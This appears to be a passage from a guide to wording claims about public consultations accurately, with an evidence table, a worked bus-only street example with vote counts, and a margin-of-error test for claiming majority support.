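| "Some participants said" | Contributions from at least two people who made the point with the same stance, strength and conditions, preferably with the number | Whether anyone else agrees |
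| "Voters in this process endorsed" | A recorded vote on the exact final text, in which people could reject it and which met a threshold chosen beforehand, with the turnout and the results by group | What everyone else thinks |
| "The public supports" | A vote open to the whole population with a high turnout, or a random sample with few refusals, on the exact text and with a date | Whether support will last, and whether the council should act on it |

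A sentence doesn't have to pass through every row. No resident wrote the bargain over deliveries, so "some participants said" would be false however many people later voted for it. The accurate wording is "Voters in this process endorsed a proposal that a model drafted", followed by the vote counts, which were 84 of 120 overall and 12 of 30 among voters who live on the street. "Endorsed" is accurate only if 84 votes met the threshold the city had set.

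To claim that most of the public supports something, the city needs a majority that survives the margin of error. If a share p of n randomly chosen people are in favour, the test is:

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) > 0.5

With 54% in favour, a sample of 1,000 passes because the low end of the range is 50.9%, but a sample of 400 fails because the low end is 49.1%. The formula applies only if everyone in the sample answers. If many people don't, the range is much wider, as it was when 80 of the 200 residents didn't vote on the bargain.

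Even a good random sample may not represent current public opinion if its members have spent a weekend hearing from experts. Their conclusions may be better informed than other people's, but the published wording should make that difference clear: "After hearing arguments on both sides, 54% of a random sample of residents supported the closure."

The test should cover headlines and press releases, because many people will read nothing else. "Residents back bus-only street" fails it, while "Voters in street consultation accept closure with deliveries before ten" passes and is still short enough for a headline.
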